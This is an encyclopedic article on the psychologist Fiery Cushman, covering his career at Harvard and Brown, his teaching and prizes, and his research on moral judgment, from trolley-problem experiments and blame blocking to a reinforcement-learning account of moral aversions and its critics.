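# Fiery Cushman: career and research in moral psychology

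## Education, appointments and present role

Fiery Cushman is an American psychologist who studies moral judgment, or how people decide whether an act is wrong or permissible and whether someone deserves blame or punishment. He is a professor of psychology at Harvard University, where he directs the Moral Psychology Research Laboratory. The biography in Edge's *Fiery Cushman* summarizes his research as the study of why people sometimes punish accidents and when they think it acceptable to sacrifice one person for the good of many.

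Cushman tries to explain moral judgment by its function. People use punishment and reward to change how others behave. According to Harvard University's *Fiery Cushman*, one function of morality is therefore to teach others how to act, and a complementary function is to learn how to act oneself. The laboratory's methods include surveys, economic games, brain imaging, studies of infants and mathematical modeling. Its stated aims also include using moral judgment to study broader questions, such as how much of thought is innate and how automatic responses relate to deliberate control.

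### The trolley problem and dual-process theory

Much of the work starts from the trolley problem, a family of imagined cases in which killing one person would save five. In one case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can throw a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone into the trolley's path. Cushman says in Brown University's *Fiery Cushman* that roughly 90 percent of people would flip the switch, but only about 10 percent would push.

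Because the death toll stays the same, the difference must come from how people think about the means. Several factors could still explain it, since the person who pushes both touches the victim and uses the victim's body to stop the trolley. Cushman's early experiments, with Marc Hauser and Liane Young, tried to separate such factors.

Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, made the best-known attempt to explain the gap. Before his career, the problem was discussed mostly in philosophy classrooms, according to The Harvard Crimson (2016). Greene's dual-process theory holds that quick emotional responses and slower reasoning compete in moral judgment. The thought of pushing a person sets off a strong emotional reaction that overrides the conclusion that five lives count for more than one. The thought of flipping a switch sets off a much weaker reaction, so the conclusion prevails. As Cushman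 has described it, Greene's explanation for the difference is evolutionary. Our ancestors could hurt each other only at close quarters, so people evolved an aversion to punching and biting but not to harming others from a distance.

The theory is about what causes moral judgments, so someone could accept that a gut reaction makes people refuse to push and still hold that refusing is right. Cushman kept the idea of two competing processes but later replaced much of the evolutionary account of their origins with one about learning.

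### From biology to moral psychology

Cushman first heard the trolley problem in a high-school class in Washington, D.C., and by his own account talked about it for months. He entered Harvard in 1999 and concentrated in biology. He told the Crimson that he was reading books on the evolution of cooperation while his courses covered protein kinases and signaling pathways inside cells, and that he took a lot of philosophy on the side. In the spring of his third year, a roommate recommended a moral psychology course taught by Marc Hauser, who ran a primate laboratory and suggested that Cushman work there.

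Cushman received his biology degree in 2003, spent a year in Hauser's laboratory and then began a doctorate in psychology at Harvard. He applied nowhere else because he thought no other department would take someone with no thesis and few psychology courses. He received his doctorate in 2008.

Cushman then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard, with Greene as his adviser, probably from 2008 to 2011. He received his doctorate in 2008 and began his next appointment in the summer of 2011. The Crimson gives the fellowship's length as two years, but the newspaper may have counted only part of that time.

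### Brown, the laboratory and the return to Harvard

In 2011 Cushman joined Brown University's Department of Cognitive, Linguistic, and Psychological Sciences. Brown had formed it the year before by merging two departments, and had created two posts in social psychology as part of that change. Bertram Malle took the first and Cushman the second, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Social psych prof. to leave as course popularity surges*. The merged department suited Cushman, who told Brown that morality is a topic in social psychology but that his training and some of his techniques came from cognitive science.

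Some biographical summaries give Cushman's rank at Brown as associate professor, which is almost certainly a mistake. Brown's announcement and Harvard's biography both give the rank as assistant professor. Cushman also held Brown's Henry Merritt Wriston Fellowship, which is open only to untenured assistant professors and lecturers, according to Brown University's *Andrea Flores Awarded Henry Merritt Wriston Fellowship* (2020).

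The Moral Psychology Research Laboratory also seems to have begun at Brown. In spring 2014, before Cushman had left, the Herald described an undergraduate, Adam Morris, as working in "Cushman's moral psychology lab". Morris was due to graduate in 2015 and, according to the Crimson, had worked with Cushman since his second year, so they started working together in 2012 or 2013. Neither university's biography of Cushman gives a founding date for the lab, but it may well go back to Cushman's first year at Brown.

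Cushman gave a talk at Harvard in September 2013, after which the faculty expressed interest in interviewing him for one of two open positions in social psychology. He moved to Harvard in 2014. Sources disagree about his rank in the following years. The Crimson called him "a new associate professor" in February 2016, but the Harvard psychology department's 2018 award notice, *Cushman Receives APA Early Career Award*, lists him as "Assistant Professor". The department is the better authority on its own staff, and the rank it gives fits his later appointments as John L. Loeb Associate Professor of the Social Sciences from 2018 to 2021 and full professor since 2021.

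### Teaching

Cushman taught Brown's introductory social psychology course, and its enrollment grew quickly. The course had averaged 88 students between 1995 and 2007 and 155 between 2008 and 2010. Cushman's first class, in spring 2012, had 280. The department capped the second at 300 because it was short of teaching assistants, and the third, in 2014, reached 366.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to Cushman. Numbers had been climbing before he arrived, and social psychology was attracting more people. Malle told the Herald that the number of doctoral applicants specifically interested in the field had risen from 40 to 90 in five years. Morris, a teaching assistant on the course, gave Cushman most of the credit, but he was also a member of the laboratory and so not a neutral source. Cushman said he did not know the reason. Brown's students nominated him for a teaching and advising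 award, which their council gave him in March 2014.

He has taught the equivalent Harvard course, Psychology 15, since 2014. In spring 2018 it had 338 undergraduates, tying it for the fifth-largest course in the college, according to The Harvard Crimson. He builds a course around an argument that may be wrong, for instance about what makes humans unique as a species, and has students decide whether they believe it, learning the standard material along the way. In May 2023 Harvard named him a Harvard College Professor, a five-year title for distinguished undergraduate teaching that comes with research money, a summer salary or a semester of leave, according to Harvard Gazette's *5 faculty members named Harvard College Professors* (2023). He was one of five recipients that year from a faculty of more than 700, according to Harvard University's *Fiery Cushman named Harvard College Professor*.

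### Prizes and funding

Cushman won two of his main research prizes in 2014. One was the Stanton Prize, which the Society for Philosophy and Psychology gives to a young scholar who has begun to make significant contributions across both fields and has been active in the society. The society's *Prizes* also lists Greene (2012) and Young (2016) as winners.

The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) gave Cushman its Daniel M. Wegner Theoretical Innovation Prize for the article "Action, outcome, and value", which set out the learning-based version of dual-process theory. Bertram Gawronski and Joseph Cesario also received the prize that year, for a different article. According to SPSP's *Wegner Theoretical Innovation Prize*, the judges look for new ideas likely to generate research. An article can win before much evidence supports it, even at the risk that later data will count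 against it, so the award is not a verdict on the theory.

In January 2018 Harvard announced that the American Psychological Association had given Cushman its Distinguished Scientific Award for an early-career contribution. Cushman teaches social psychology, but the award was in the area of cognition and human learning.

The National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and the John Templeton Foundation have funded the research. One Templeton grant, "Reasoning in moral thought and action", ran from 2018 to 2022 and was worth $2,743,961. Young led it and Cushman was co-investigator, according to the curriculum vitae in Boston College's *Liane Young*.

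### Collaborators

Cushman's collaborators fall roughly into periods. In graduate school, he first worked with Hauser and Young on how people judge harm. Young, who also received a Harvard doctorate in 2008, is now a professor at Boston College, and the Templeton grant shows how long their partnership has lasted. Cushman next studied moral dilemmas with Greene, who was his postdoctoral adviser from 2008 and later a colleague with a neighboring office.

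After moving to Brown, Cushman began working with people who knew reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns which actions to take from the rewards and punishments that follow them. One was Michael Littman, a Brown computer scientist who specializes in it. From the mid-2010s, Mark Ho worked with Littman and Cushman on how people teach one another through reward and punishment. Morris followed Cushman to Harvard as a doctoral student in 2015 and has worked with him on habit, choice and punishment. After returning to Harvard, Cushman also began working with Samuel Gershman, a colleague there who builds computational models of learning, on when people plan and when they fall back on a method that takes less computation.

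Cushman has worked with a third set of collaborators on the theory of morality as agreement, which took shape from about 2020. Sydney Levine and Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with him on universalization, which means judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone who wanted to do it felt free to. Harvard University's *Sydney Levine* lists Levine as an associate of Cushman's laboratory. More recently, Arthur Le Pargneux has worked with Cushman on bargaining and moral judgment.

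### Present role and recent projects

As of July 2026, Cushman was professor of psychology, director of the laboratory and the department's director of graduate studies. He has also served on the selection committee for the Rumelhart Prize, a $100,000 annual award for work on the theoretical foundations of human cognition (Cognitive Science Society, *David E. Rumelhart Prize*).

Some of his recent interests lie outside the three bodies of research he is best known for. In 2023 he told the Gazette that he was trying to understand which thoughts come to mind unprompted. Someone choosing where to have lunch in a large city, for example, considers only a handful of restaurants, and Cushman wanted to know how the mind selects those few.

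Cushman has also studied how people save mental effort when thinking about other minds. Psychologists often say that people use a "theory of mind" to infer what someone believes and wants from what that person does. This inference takes effort, and much everyday behavior is predictable without it. For example, one can expect a colleague to go to lunch at noon without considering what the colleague believes about the menu. In *Belief Neglect*, Nasvytis, Gershman and Cushman found that participants ignored other agents' beliefs when they did not need them to predict behavior. This was apparently the default, and participants became sensitive to beliefs only after training on a task that required them to consider beliefs. The result suggests that people who fail to consider someone's beliefs may still be able to do so.

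The project on charitable giving began after the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and two colleagues had tried several times, without success, to write arguments that would lead people to donate more. Moving stories about rescued children did increase donations. Schwitzgebel and Cushman then offered $1,000, half of it for a charity of the winner's choice, for an argument that would raise donations more than a control text. They received ninety entries, mostly from professional philosophers, psychologists and behavioral economists. In the winning entry, Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer point out that $25 can save a child in a developing country from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection, and ask readers what they would give to save their own child's sight.

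Schwitzgebel and Cushman then studied the whole collection of arguments with Kirstan Brodie and Jason Nemirow in *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*. In the first study, 2,161 participants read either a control text or one of five promising arguments, then decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to give away. Those who read an argument gave about $1 more on average. The second study divided all 90 arguments among 8,982 participants. Donations tended to be higher when arguments mentioned children, named the specific effects of a donation or stressed that a small cost could bring a large benefit. Answering objections and appealing to religion, experts or self-interest were weaker predictors of donations. The arguments differed from one another in many ways at once, so the second study cannot show that mentioning children would make a weak argument more effective. Giving away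 part of a bonus also tells us little about how people give from their savings. Schwitzgebel and Brodie were due to present the paper on October 30, 2025, in a series that Bauer (2025) announced.

Cushman has also helped test the methods used in much of this research. Participants who guess what an experimenter hopes to find may act to confirm it, which psychologists call a demand effect. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Cushman, tested for this in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025). They randomly told some of 2,254 online participants the hypothesis of their study. One experiment used a dictator game, in which a player decides how to split money with someone who has no say. Another used a moral dilemma, and the third used an attempt to change attitudes toward a group. Being told the hypothesis changed participants' beliefs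 about it, but the team found no evidence that it changed their behavior, judgments or attitudes.

That is somewhat reassuring for online studies of moral dilemmas. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pools 252 effects from 52 studies and reports an average shift toward the stated hypothesis of about a fifth of a standard deviation, with wide variation between effects. Three null results are compatible with that average. They make it less likely that demand explains findings from similar online tasks, but they don't show how much it matters in a laboratory with the experimenter in the room.

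## How people judge harm: the studies with Hauser, Young and Greene

Cushman's early experiments took the trolley problem apart by changing one feature at a time.

### Three principles of harm

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three principles:

- The action principle: causing harm by acting is worse than causing equal harm by failing to act.
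- The intention principle: harm that someone intends as a means to a goal is worse than equal harm that the person only foresees as a side effect. Philosophers call this the doctrine of double effect.
- The contact principle: harming someone through physical contact is worse than causing equal harm without it.

In one of their cases, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar. The man's body slows the boxcar, saving five people farther along the track. Frank gets the same result by pushing the man, so comparing Frank with Evan tests the contact principle. Jeff lets the man fall by not pulling a lever that would have prevented it, so comparing Jeff with Evan tests the action principle. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track but also drops a man in its path there. Dennis doesn't use the man's body to save the five, so comparing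 Dennis with Evan tests the intention principle.

The participants, 332 visitors to a website, rated each act from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Average ratings differed in the predicted direction in all 18 matched pairs, six for each principle, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. In the boxcar cases the gap was 1.07 points for contact, 0.70 for action and 0.50 for intention.

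Participants then saw pairs of their own ratings side by side and had to explain why they differed. The team counted an explanation as sufficient if it named a difference between the cases that could account for the ratings. In 95 percent of sufficient explanations, that difference was the principle under test.

| Share of explanations in which participants | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
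| gave a sufficient reason | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| said they were unsure how to justify the ratings | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| denied any moral difference between the cases | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| claimed a mistake or assumed facts not in the case | 10% | 29% | 32% |

People followed the intention principle but mostly could not state it. They could often identify contact as the difference but were less willing to defend it. One participant described being "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing".

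Psychologists at the time disagreed about whether people reason their way to moral judgments or have an intuition first and find reasons for it later. The results suggest that the answer varies by principle. The evidence against conscious reasoning in the intention cases is stronger than the evidence for it in the action cases, because people who can state a principle may have worked it out only when asked. Cushman, the first author, classified the explanations with a colleague who knew the research, and Young broke ties. The two coders agreed on 89 percent of decisions about sufficiency.

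Cushman and Young (2011) later argued that the action and intention principles may not be specifically moral. The same distinctions affect nonmoral judgments about causation and intention, and Cushman and Young found evidence that they affect moral judgments through these nonmoral ones. If so, people can judge a harmful side effect less harshly because they see it as less intentional, without needing a stored moral rule about side effects.

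### Brain damage and emotional responses

Greene's dual-process theory holds that an emotional reaction makes people refuse to push the man in the footbridge dilemma. Brain imaging had shown activity in regions associated with emotion during moral judgment, but the emotion could have followed the judgment instead of causing it. Studying patients who had lost much of their emotional response was a better way to test the theory.

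In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues studied six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. All six had weak bodily reactions to emotionally charged pictures, and their families' accounts and clinical interviews indicated reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Their general intelligence was largely intact. The researchers compared them with 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. Koenigs and Young were joint lead authors, and Cushman was the fifth of seven authors.

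All the participants judged 50 scenarios. Eighteen involved no moral question, 11 were "impersonal" dilemmas such as diverting a boxcar, and 21 were "personal" dilemmas such as pushing someone off a bridge. The researchers called a choice utilitarian if it meant accepting a harm to produce the most overall welfare. The groups did not differ significantly on the nonmoral or impersonal scenarios, but the patients endorsed more of the personal harms.

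The difference came entirely from 13 "high-conflict" dilemmas, such as whether a parent should smother a baby to save a number of people, on which the comparison groups were divided. The patients' odds of endorsing the proposed act were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the group with other brain damage. In the eight "low-conflict" dilemmas, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, the patients rejected every proposed act.

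This is good evidence that emotion affects some moral judgments, though the study had only six patients and the comparison with healthy people only just reached statistical significance. The damage also affects emotion differently in different situations, rather than simply reducing it. In an earlier bargaining experiment, patients with similar damage rejected unfair offers unusually often, which the researchers attributed to poorly controlled anger.

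The word "utilitarian" may mislead here, because someone might endorse killing one to save five out of concern for everyone's welfare, or simply because harming people bothers them less than it bothers others. Caltech's *Certain Types of Brain Damage Can Improve Utilitarian Moral Judgments, Research Shows* makes the patients sound like better utilitarians, which the experiment can't establish. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) gives more reason for doubt. It compared people's dilemma ratings with their scores on the two parts of a utilitarianism questionnaire. Accepting sacrifice correlated with a general willingness to do harm for good ends (0.40 to 0.45), but only weakly with impartial concern for others' welfare (0.05 to 0.20).

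One reply is that the patients were not indifferent to harm. They rejected it when the only benefit was convenience and accepted it more often when it would save lives. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that, without the usual emotional reaction, the patients relied on explicit norms they still knew against hurting people and in favor of the greater good. Another reply is that "utilitarian" describes the answer rather than the motive, which is how Bago and colleagues use the word. Both replies have force, because the claim that emotion contributes to refusing does not require the patients to be benevolent. But a single scale from "unacceptable" to "acceptable" cannot distinguish a stronger wish to save lives from a weaker aversion to killing.

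### Wrongness, blame and punishment

*Crime and punishment* (2008), which Cushman wrote alone, begins with two drunk drivers who lose control on an icy road. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine in Massachusetts. The other hits a child and faces at least two and a half years in prison. Their conduct seems equally wrong, but few people would give them the same punishment.

To find out what each kind of judgment depends on, Cushman varied what a person believed, what the person wanted and what happened. In one scenario, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. She may or may not believe that the heat will burn her partner, and may or may not want it to. Her partner then either gets burned or lets go in time. There were eight such scenarios, each with all eight combinations of belief, desire and outcome, and a separate group of 160 people answered each question. The table gives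 the share of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behavior? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame is deserved? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment is deserved? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Attempts and accidents show most clearly that outcomes affect judgments of blame and punishment more than judgments of wrongness. Suppose that Jenny expects and wants to burn her partner, but the partner lets go and isn't burned. Compared with a successful attempt, the failure lowers blame and punishment much more than it lowers wrongness. Now suppose that Jenny neither expects nor wants any injury, but her partner is burned. Compared with the same weld without an injury, the burn raises blame and punishment more than it raises wrongness.

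Cushman proposed that people judge harm using two processes. In one, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an act and examine the mental state of the person who did it. Judgments of wrongness rely almost entirely on the second process, while judgments of blame and punishment rely on both. The usual alternative theory is that people combine cause and intention before they make any of these judgments.

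The two-process account predicts, oddly, that people will punish a failed attacker less if something else happens to hurt the victim, an effect Cushman called "blame blocking". When the victim is hurt, people should look for the cause, find that it wasn't the attacker, and reduce the punishment. If no harm occurs, they have no cause to look for and should judge the attacker by his intention.

He tested it with a story about a runner who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival has a fatal allergy to them. In one version the rival is unharmed, and in the other the rival dies from hazelnuts that were already in the salad. Of the 200 people who read each version, 19.5 percent assigned the runner no prison time when the rival lived and 34.5 percent when the rival died. In a second sample, with 100 people per version, the figures were 16 and 45 percent. Those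 who did assign prison time gave similar sentences in both versions.

The second sample matters because Cushman noticed the all-or-nothing pattern only after the planned comparison of sentence lengths in the first sample was not statistically significant. But participants in both samples read the same pair of stories. The death version, as printed in the paper, also says at one point that the poisoner is the one with the hazelnut allergy, which may have confused some participants if they saw that wording. An earlier experiment with the welding scenario and seven others also found blame blocking, so the evidence for the effect does not come only from the poisoning story.

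Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, still draw on these experiments to explain why judgments of wrongness depend so heavily on what the agent believed and wanted. Because wrongness and blame are distinct judgments, researchers cannot treat "How wrong was it?" and "How much blame?" as interchangeable questions.

### Pushing and personal force

In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Greene, Cushman and four colleagues returned to the footbridge dilemma and asked whether physical contact was what had bothered people in the 2006 study. They proposed that it was instead "personal force", which is present when the agent's own muscles generate the force that acts on the victim. Pushing someone with a pole involves personal force without contact, while opening a trapdoor with a switch involves neither.

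People in public places in New York and Boston each judged one version of the footbridge case. They rated pushing the victim with a pole about as unacceptable as pushing by hand, and standing next to the victim made no detectable difference. They rated using a pole significantly worse than using a switch, by 0.40 standard deviations. A second experiment, with 91 people, used an overloaded speedboat instead. On a seven-point scale of permissibility, throwing a passenger overboard averaged 2.28 by hand and 2.33 with an oar, while accelerating so that the passenger fell off averaged 3.3.

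The next experiment tested whether the effect of personal force depends on intention, with 366 people and four new cases. In two of them, a diverted trolley kills someone, either as the means of stopping it or as a side effect. In the other two, Joe must cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and either knocks a man off by running into him or deliberately pushes him out of the way. Only the deliberate push received significantly lower ratings than the rest, so personal force made a detectable difference only when Joe used it intentionally.

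The team then reanalyzed the 2006 data and again found that personal force mattered only for intended harm. But in the 2006 data, intention still had an effect without personal force, though a weaker one, while the new experiment had found none. It seems safer to conclude that force and intention strengthen each other's effects than that intention has no effect alone.

The result also raises a problem for philosophers who defend the doctrine of double effect by appealing to intuitions about cases. If those intuitions depend partly on whether someone used muscle power, they give weaker support to a principle about intention. A defender could reply that the cases do not clearly separate intended harm from harm that is a side effect. Joe needs to push the man aside but does not need him to fall, so it is debatable whether Joe intends the harm.

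### Replications and remaining doubts

In the 2009 paper, Greene and colleagues also disputed one of Cushman's earlier results. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, had used a large online sample to test the doctrine of double effect. They found that participants judged using a person to stop a trolley less acceptable than killing the person as a side effect, even when the agent only threw a switch. Greene and colleagues found no such difference and attributed the earlier result to its wording, since the victim was called a "heavy object" in only one of the cases.

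The main trolley effect from the 2007 paper has stronger support. Klein and colleagues (2018) retested it in *Many Labs 2*, which covered 28 psychology findings at sites around the world. In the original, 89 percent of participants thought it permissible to divert a train so that it killed one person instead of five, and 11 percent thought it permissible to push a man in front of a train. In the replication, with 6,842 participants, the figures were 71 and 17 percent. The effect size fell from 2.50 standard deviations to 1.35, which is still very large for psychology.

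Participants' prior familiarity with the problem explains little of the drop. The effect was 1.47 among people who had not seen the problem before and 1.20 among those who had. The replication also does not show why people object to pushing, because the two cases differ in intention, contact and personal force at once.

Bago and colleagues' replication of the 2009 experiments is the better test of that question. They collected data from 27,502 people in 45 countries, which they grouped into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters, and found an effect of personal force in all three. In the trolley cases, the effect ranged from 0.29 to 0.51 standard deviations. The combined effect of force and intention was clear in the Western cluster, but the main analyses were inconclusive in the other two.

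The combined effect may still exist outside the West. The main analyses excluded about 81 percent of participants, mostly because they already knew the dilemmas or failed attention checks. This left 323 people in the Eastern cluster and 690 in the Southern for the relevant trolley test, instead of the planned 1,800 in each. With everyone included, the evidence for the combined effect became strong in the Eastern trolley cases, but the speedboat cases remained inconclusive outside the West.

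Some of the early evidence for dual-process theory has held up less well. Greene has accepted that a reanalysis by McGuire and colleagues overturned his interpretation of the reaction times in his original study. He maintains that the theory survives because later behavioral, imaging and patient studies support it independently. The theory now depends more on other evidence, such as the brain-damage study.

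### The misconduct findings against Hauser

In August 2010 Harvard announced that an investigation had found Hauser solely responsible for eight instances of scientific misconduct. Three involved published papers, all on monkeys. He left the university in 2011. In September 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, found that he had fabricated data in one published paper and falsified results or descriptions of methods in other work. This research was also on monkeys. Hauser neither admitted nor denied misconduct.

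Cushman was not an author of any of the three published papers. Neither body's public findings addressed the papers he and Hauser wrote together, so those papers were neither faulted nor cleared. The best reason to trust the 2007 trolley effect is that other laboratories have since found it in thousands of people.

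## Moral learning: habit, foresight and punishment

Like Greene, Cushman began in psychology expecting to study how moral behavior evolved. He told The Harvard Crimson that his interests shifted after he read a textbook by computer scientists. He realized that their theories of how machines learn could also explain the difference between pushing a person and flipping a switch. If so, people could learn an aversion to pushing from what usually happens when one person pushes another, rather than being born with it.

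### Pretend violence

The best-known experiment behind this idea came before the theory. In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) asked why people find it unpleasant to harm someone. People might dread the victim's suffering, or the act itself might have become unpleasant because hitting and pushing have so often gone together with crying. If people dislike the act itself, they should react badly even when they know it can't hurt anyone.

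The team divided 108 people into three groups. One group carried out five pretend attacks. They hit a man's shin with a hammer (he wore a plastic pipe under a fake trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand with a rock, fired a fake gun in the man's face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. The experimenter told them each time that the act was pretend and would do no harm. A second group watched someone else do the same things. The third made similar movements without any violence, such as hammering an imaginary nail or slicing a cardboard loaf.

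The researchers measured total peripheral resistance, which is how strongly the blood vessels resist blood flow. It rises when the vessels narrow, as they tend to do under threat. The table gives the average change from the resting level.

| Group | While waiting to act or watch | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Performed the pretend attacks | +75 | +47 |
| Watched the pretend attacks | +34 | +10 |
| Performed harmless movements | +29 | −28 |

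People who performed the attacks reacted significantly more than the other two groups. The gap was present from the first waiting period, before anyone had done or seen anything. If the participants had only been imagining an injured man, the watchers should have reacted just as much, since they could imagine the same injury.

The argument is good, though imagining that you hurt someone may feel worse than imagining that somebody else did. The evidence is also weaker than the sample size suggests, because the team excluded 33 people from the physiological analysis for equipment failures, errors or implausible readings. The difference between performers and watchers was not far past the threshold for significance, and the two groups reported similar levels of negative feeling on a questionnaire.

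The link to moral judgment is weaker still. People with stronger reactions were less willing to endorse sacrificing one person to save several (a correlation of −0.32). But in a companion study, reactions to a stressful arithmetic task predicted ratings of a lifeboat dilemma about equally well. The correlation may therefore depend more on how people respond to stress than on how they respond to violence in particular.

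The Crimson described participants shooting at Cushman's own head and experiencing "a spike in blood pressure". But in the paper, a male research assistant played the victim, and the researchers calculated vascular resistance from blood pressure and the heart's output. The paper describes the gun inconsistently, as a disabled handgun in the introduction and a metal replica in the methods.

### Stored values and predicted consequences

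Greene's version of dual-process theory sets emotion against reasoning. In "Action, outcome, and value", Cushman (2013) argued against this division because both processes need feeling and information. Knowing that five lives are more than one won't move anybody to act unless they care about those lives, and a gut reaction depends on details such as whether the victim's death is part of the plan. Cushman proposed distinguishing the two processes by what they evaluate. One attaches value directly to actions, while the other attaches value to outcomes and selects the actions likely to bring about good ones.

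Researchers in reinforcement learning had already described two methods that fit this division. Model-based learning means choosing an action by predicting its consequences from a representation of the situation. Model-free learning means choosing by a stored value, based on the action's past results, without predicting its consequences. Greene illustrated the difference for the Crimson with a rat in a maze. A model-free rat has memorized "left right left right", while a model-based rat has learned the layout and can still find the cheese if someone closes a door. Planning is more flexible, but it becomes very demanding as the number of possible actions grows, whereas looking up a stored value takes almost no effort.

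A model-free learner corrects its stored value a little after each result. In standard notation, the rule is:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the stored value of an action, r is the reward that followed it (negative for a punishment), and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the learner got and what it expected. In Cushman's example, a learner expects 1.3, receives 2.0 and raises the stored value to 1.5, which implies a learning rate of about 0.29.

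Suppose that firing a gun at someone has a stored value of 0, that each firing brings a punishment of −10, and that the learning rate is 0.5. The value falls to −5 after the first punishment, −7.5 after the second and −8.75 after the third. Then someone hands the learner a disabled gun. A model-based estimate multiplies the harm by its probability, which is now zero, so the estimate is 0. The stored value is still −8.75, because the rule doesn't take into account whether the gun works. It would shrink only with practice, halving each time the learner fired the gun and nothing bad happened. *Simulating Murder* couldn't test for that, since participants performed each act only once.

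Rewards often arrive long after the actions that produced them. Model-free methods deal with this by treating a valuable action as a reward in itself. In the maze, the last turn before the cheese gains value first. The turn before that then gains value because it leads to a valuable turn, and so on back to the start. The rat learns to run the right route without any representation of where it leads.

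Real rats show signs of both methods. Experimenters trained rats to press a lever for food, fed them until they lost interest in eating, and then returned them to the lever. Under some conditions the rats kept pressing anyway, as a model-free learner would. Under others they behaved more like planners.

### Back to the footbridge

In the trolley problem, predicting consequences favors sacrificing one person, whether by pushing them or by flipping a switch, at least for someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths. Cushman points out that a planner could just as well care about reputation or the law. The stored values of the two actions differ because most pushing that people have done or seen, on playgrounds and in films, ended with someone hurt or in trouble, while flipping switches has no such history. So the two processes conflict over pushing but not over the switch.

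Cushman extended the account to two of the principles from the 2006 experiments. To use someone's death as a means, a person has to adopt "harm a person" as a subgoal, or a step in the plan. If people store values for choosing subgoals as well as for bodily movements, this one will have a bad value. Someone who diverts a trolley needs only the subgoal "divert a train", which has no history of bad outcomes. The brain circuits behind habits also seem to store values mainly for actions rather than omissions. A harmful omission should therefore provoke a weaker automatic response, and people should have to think more before condemning it. In a brain-imaging study by Cushman and others, activity in regions associated with deliberate control correlated with harsher judgments of harmful omissions but not of harmful actions.

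Cushman also defends stored values as a way of making decisions. They condense a lot of experience and are quick to use, so a person who refuses to push people will usually do well without calculating the consequences. He compares them to rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow whichever simple rules tend to produce the most welfare.

He did not offer this as a theory of all morality. For example, the aversion to sibling incest seems to have an evolved basis, and people can deliberately follow explicit rules about types of action, such as a ban on eating pork.

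### Learning without first-hand experience

The gun poses a difficulty because the update rule needs results to learn from. Presumably almost none of the participants, who were mainly Harvard undergraduates, had ever shot anyone, so they had no results of their own.

Cushman's main reply is that people can learn from observation and instruction. For example, they see shootings in films and hear what bullets do. Good evidence supports this kind of learning for unpleasant events, since people can develop a bodily reaction to a signal that predicts an electric shock without ever receiving the shock. The evidence for rewards is weaker. When people watch others win or lose, their brains show responses resembling prediction errors, but these are smaller than the responses to their own results.

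Another reply is that learned values generalize. Cushman allows stored values to attach to quite abstract actions, so a bad value for "harm a person" might come from childhood shoving and later apply to guns. The difficulty is deciding how broadly such a value applies, because the category must include firing a fake gun at an actor but exclude diverting a trolley onto a man.

When people learn what they would have gained from an option they turned down, the brain's reward responses register the missed reward, and these responses predict later choices. Imagined results might also train stored values in this way, so that someone could acquire an aversion to shooting by thinking about it. In *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, Miller and Cushman (2013) proposed that people also draw on their own aversions when they condemn others. They imagine doing what someone else did and judge it partly by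 how bad that feels.

In support, Cushman cites a study in which people rated how upset they would be by various events. Some were harmless acts that are unpleasant to perform, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife. Others were injuries that are painful to watch, such as a football player breaking a leg. Discomfort with performing the harmless acts strongly predicted disapproval of sacrificing one person for several, even when the two tests were two years apart. Discomfort at seeing injuries predicted it weakly or not at all.

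These replies make it believable that someone who has never held a gun could have a negative stored value for firing one. But they also make the theory harder to test, because if a parent can instill that value by telling a child that shooting people is terrible, the same conversation could have taught the child a rule.

### Ayars's critique

Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, argued for an explanation based on rules. ("Deontological" here describes the refusal to sacrifice one person even to save five.) Ayars's central objection is that disliking an act is different from thinking it wrong. In one example, Sam has coffee at the same shop every morning until an armed robber threatens the customers. Sam may then dread coffee shops but won't think it immoral to visit one. Likewise, people who shudder at firing a fake gun presumably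 don't believe they have done anything wrong.

Ayars suggests that people condemn an act when they recognize that it breaks a rule, and that learned aversion may give the rule its force. The stage-knife study is consistent with this, because people who take rules against violence seriously may also dislike pretending to break them. The coffee-shop case makes it hard to believe that aversion alone is enough to explain condemnation. But adding rules would make Cushman's theory less attractive, since much of its appeal was that it explained trolley judgments without them.

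Ayars also doubts that people's histories matter in the way the theory requires. Boys commit and watch more violence than girls, and poorer people see more of it than richer people, yet the great majority in every group condemn the push, and even three-year-olds do. People also rate pushing someone with a pole about as harshly as pushing by hand, although few can have seen it done with a pole.

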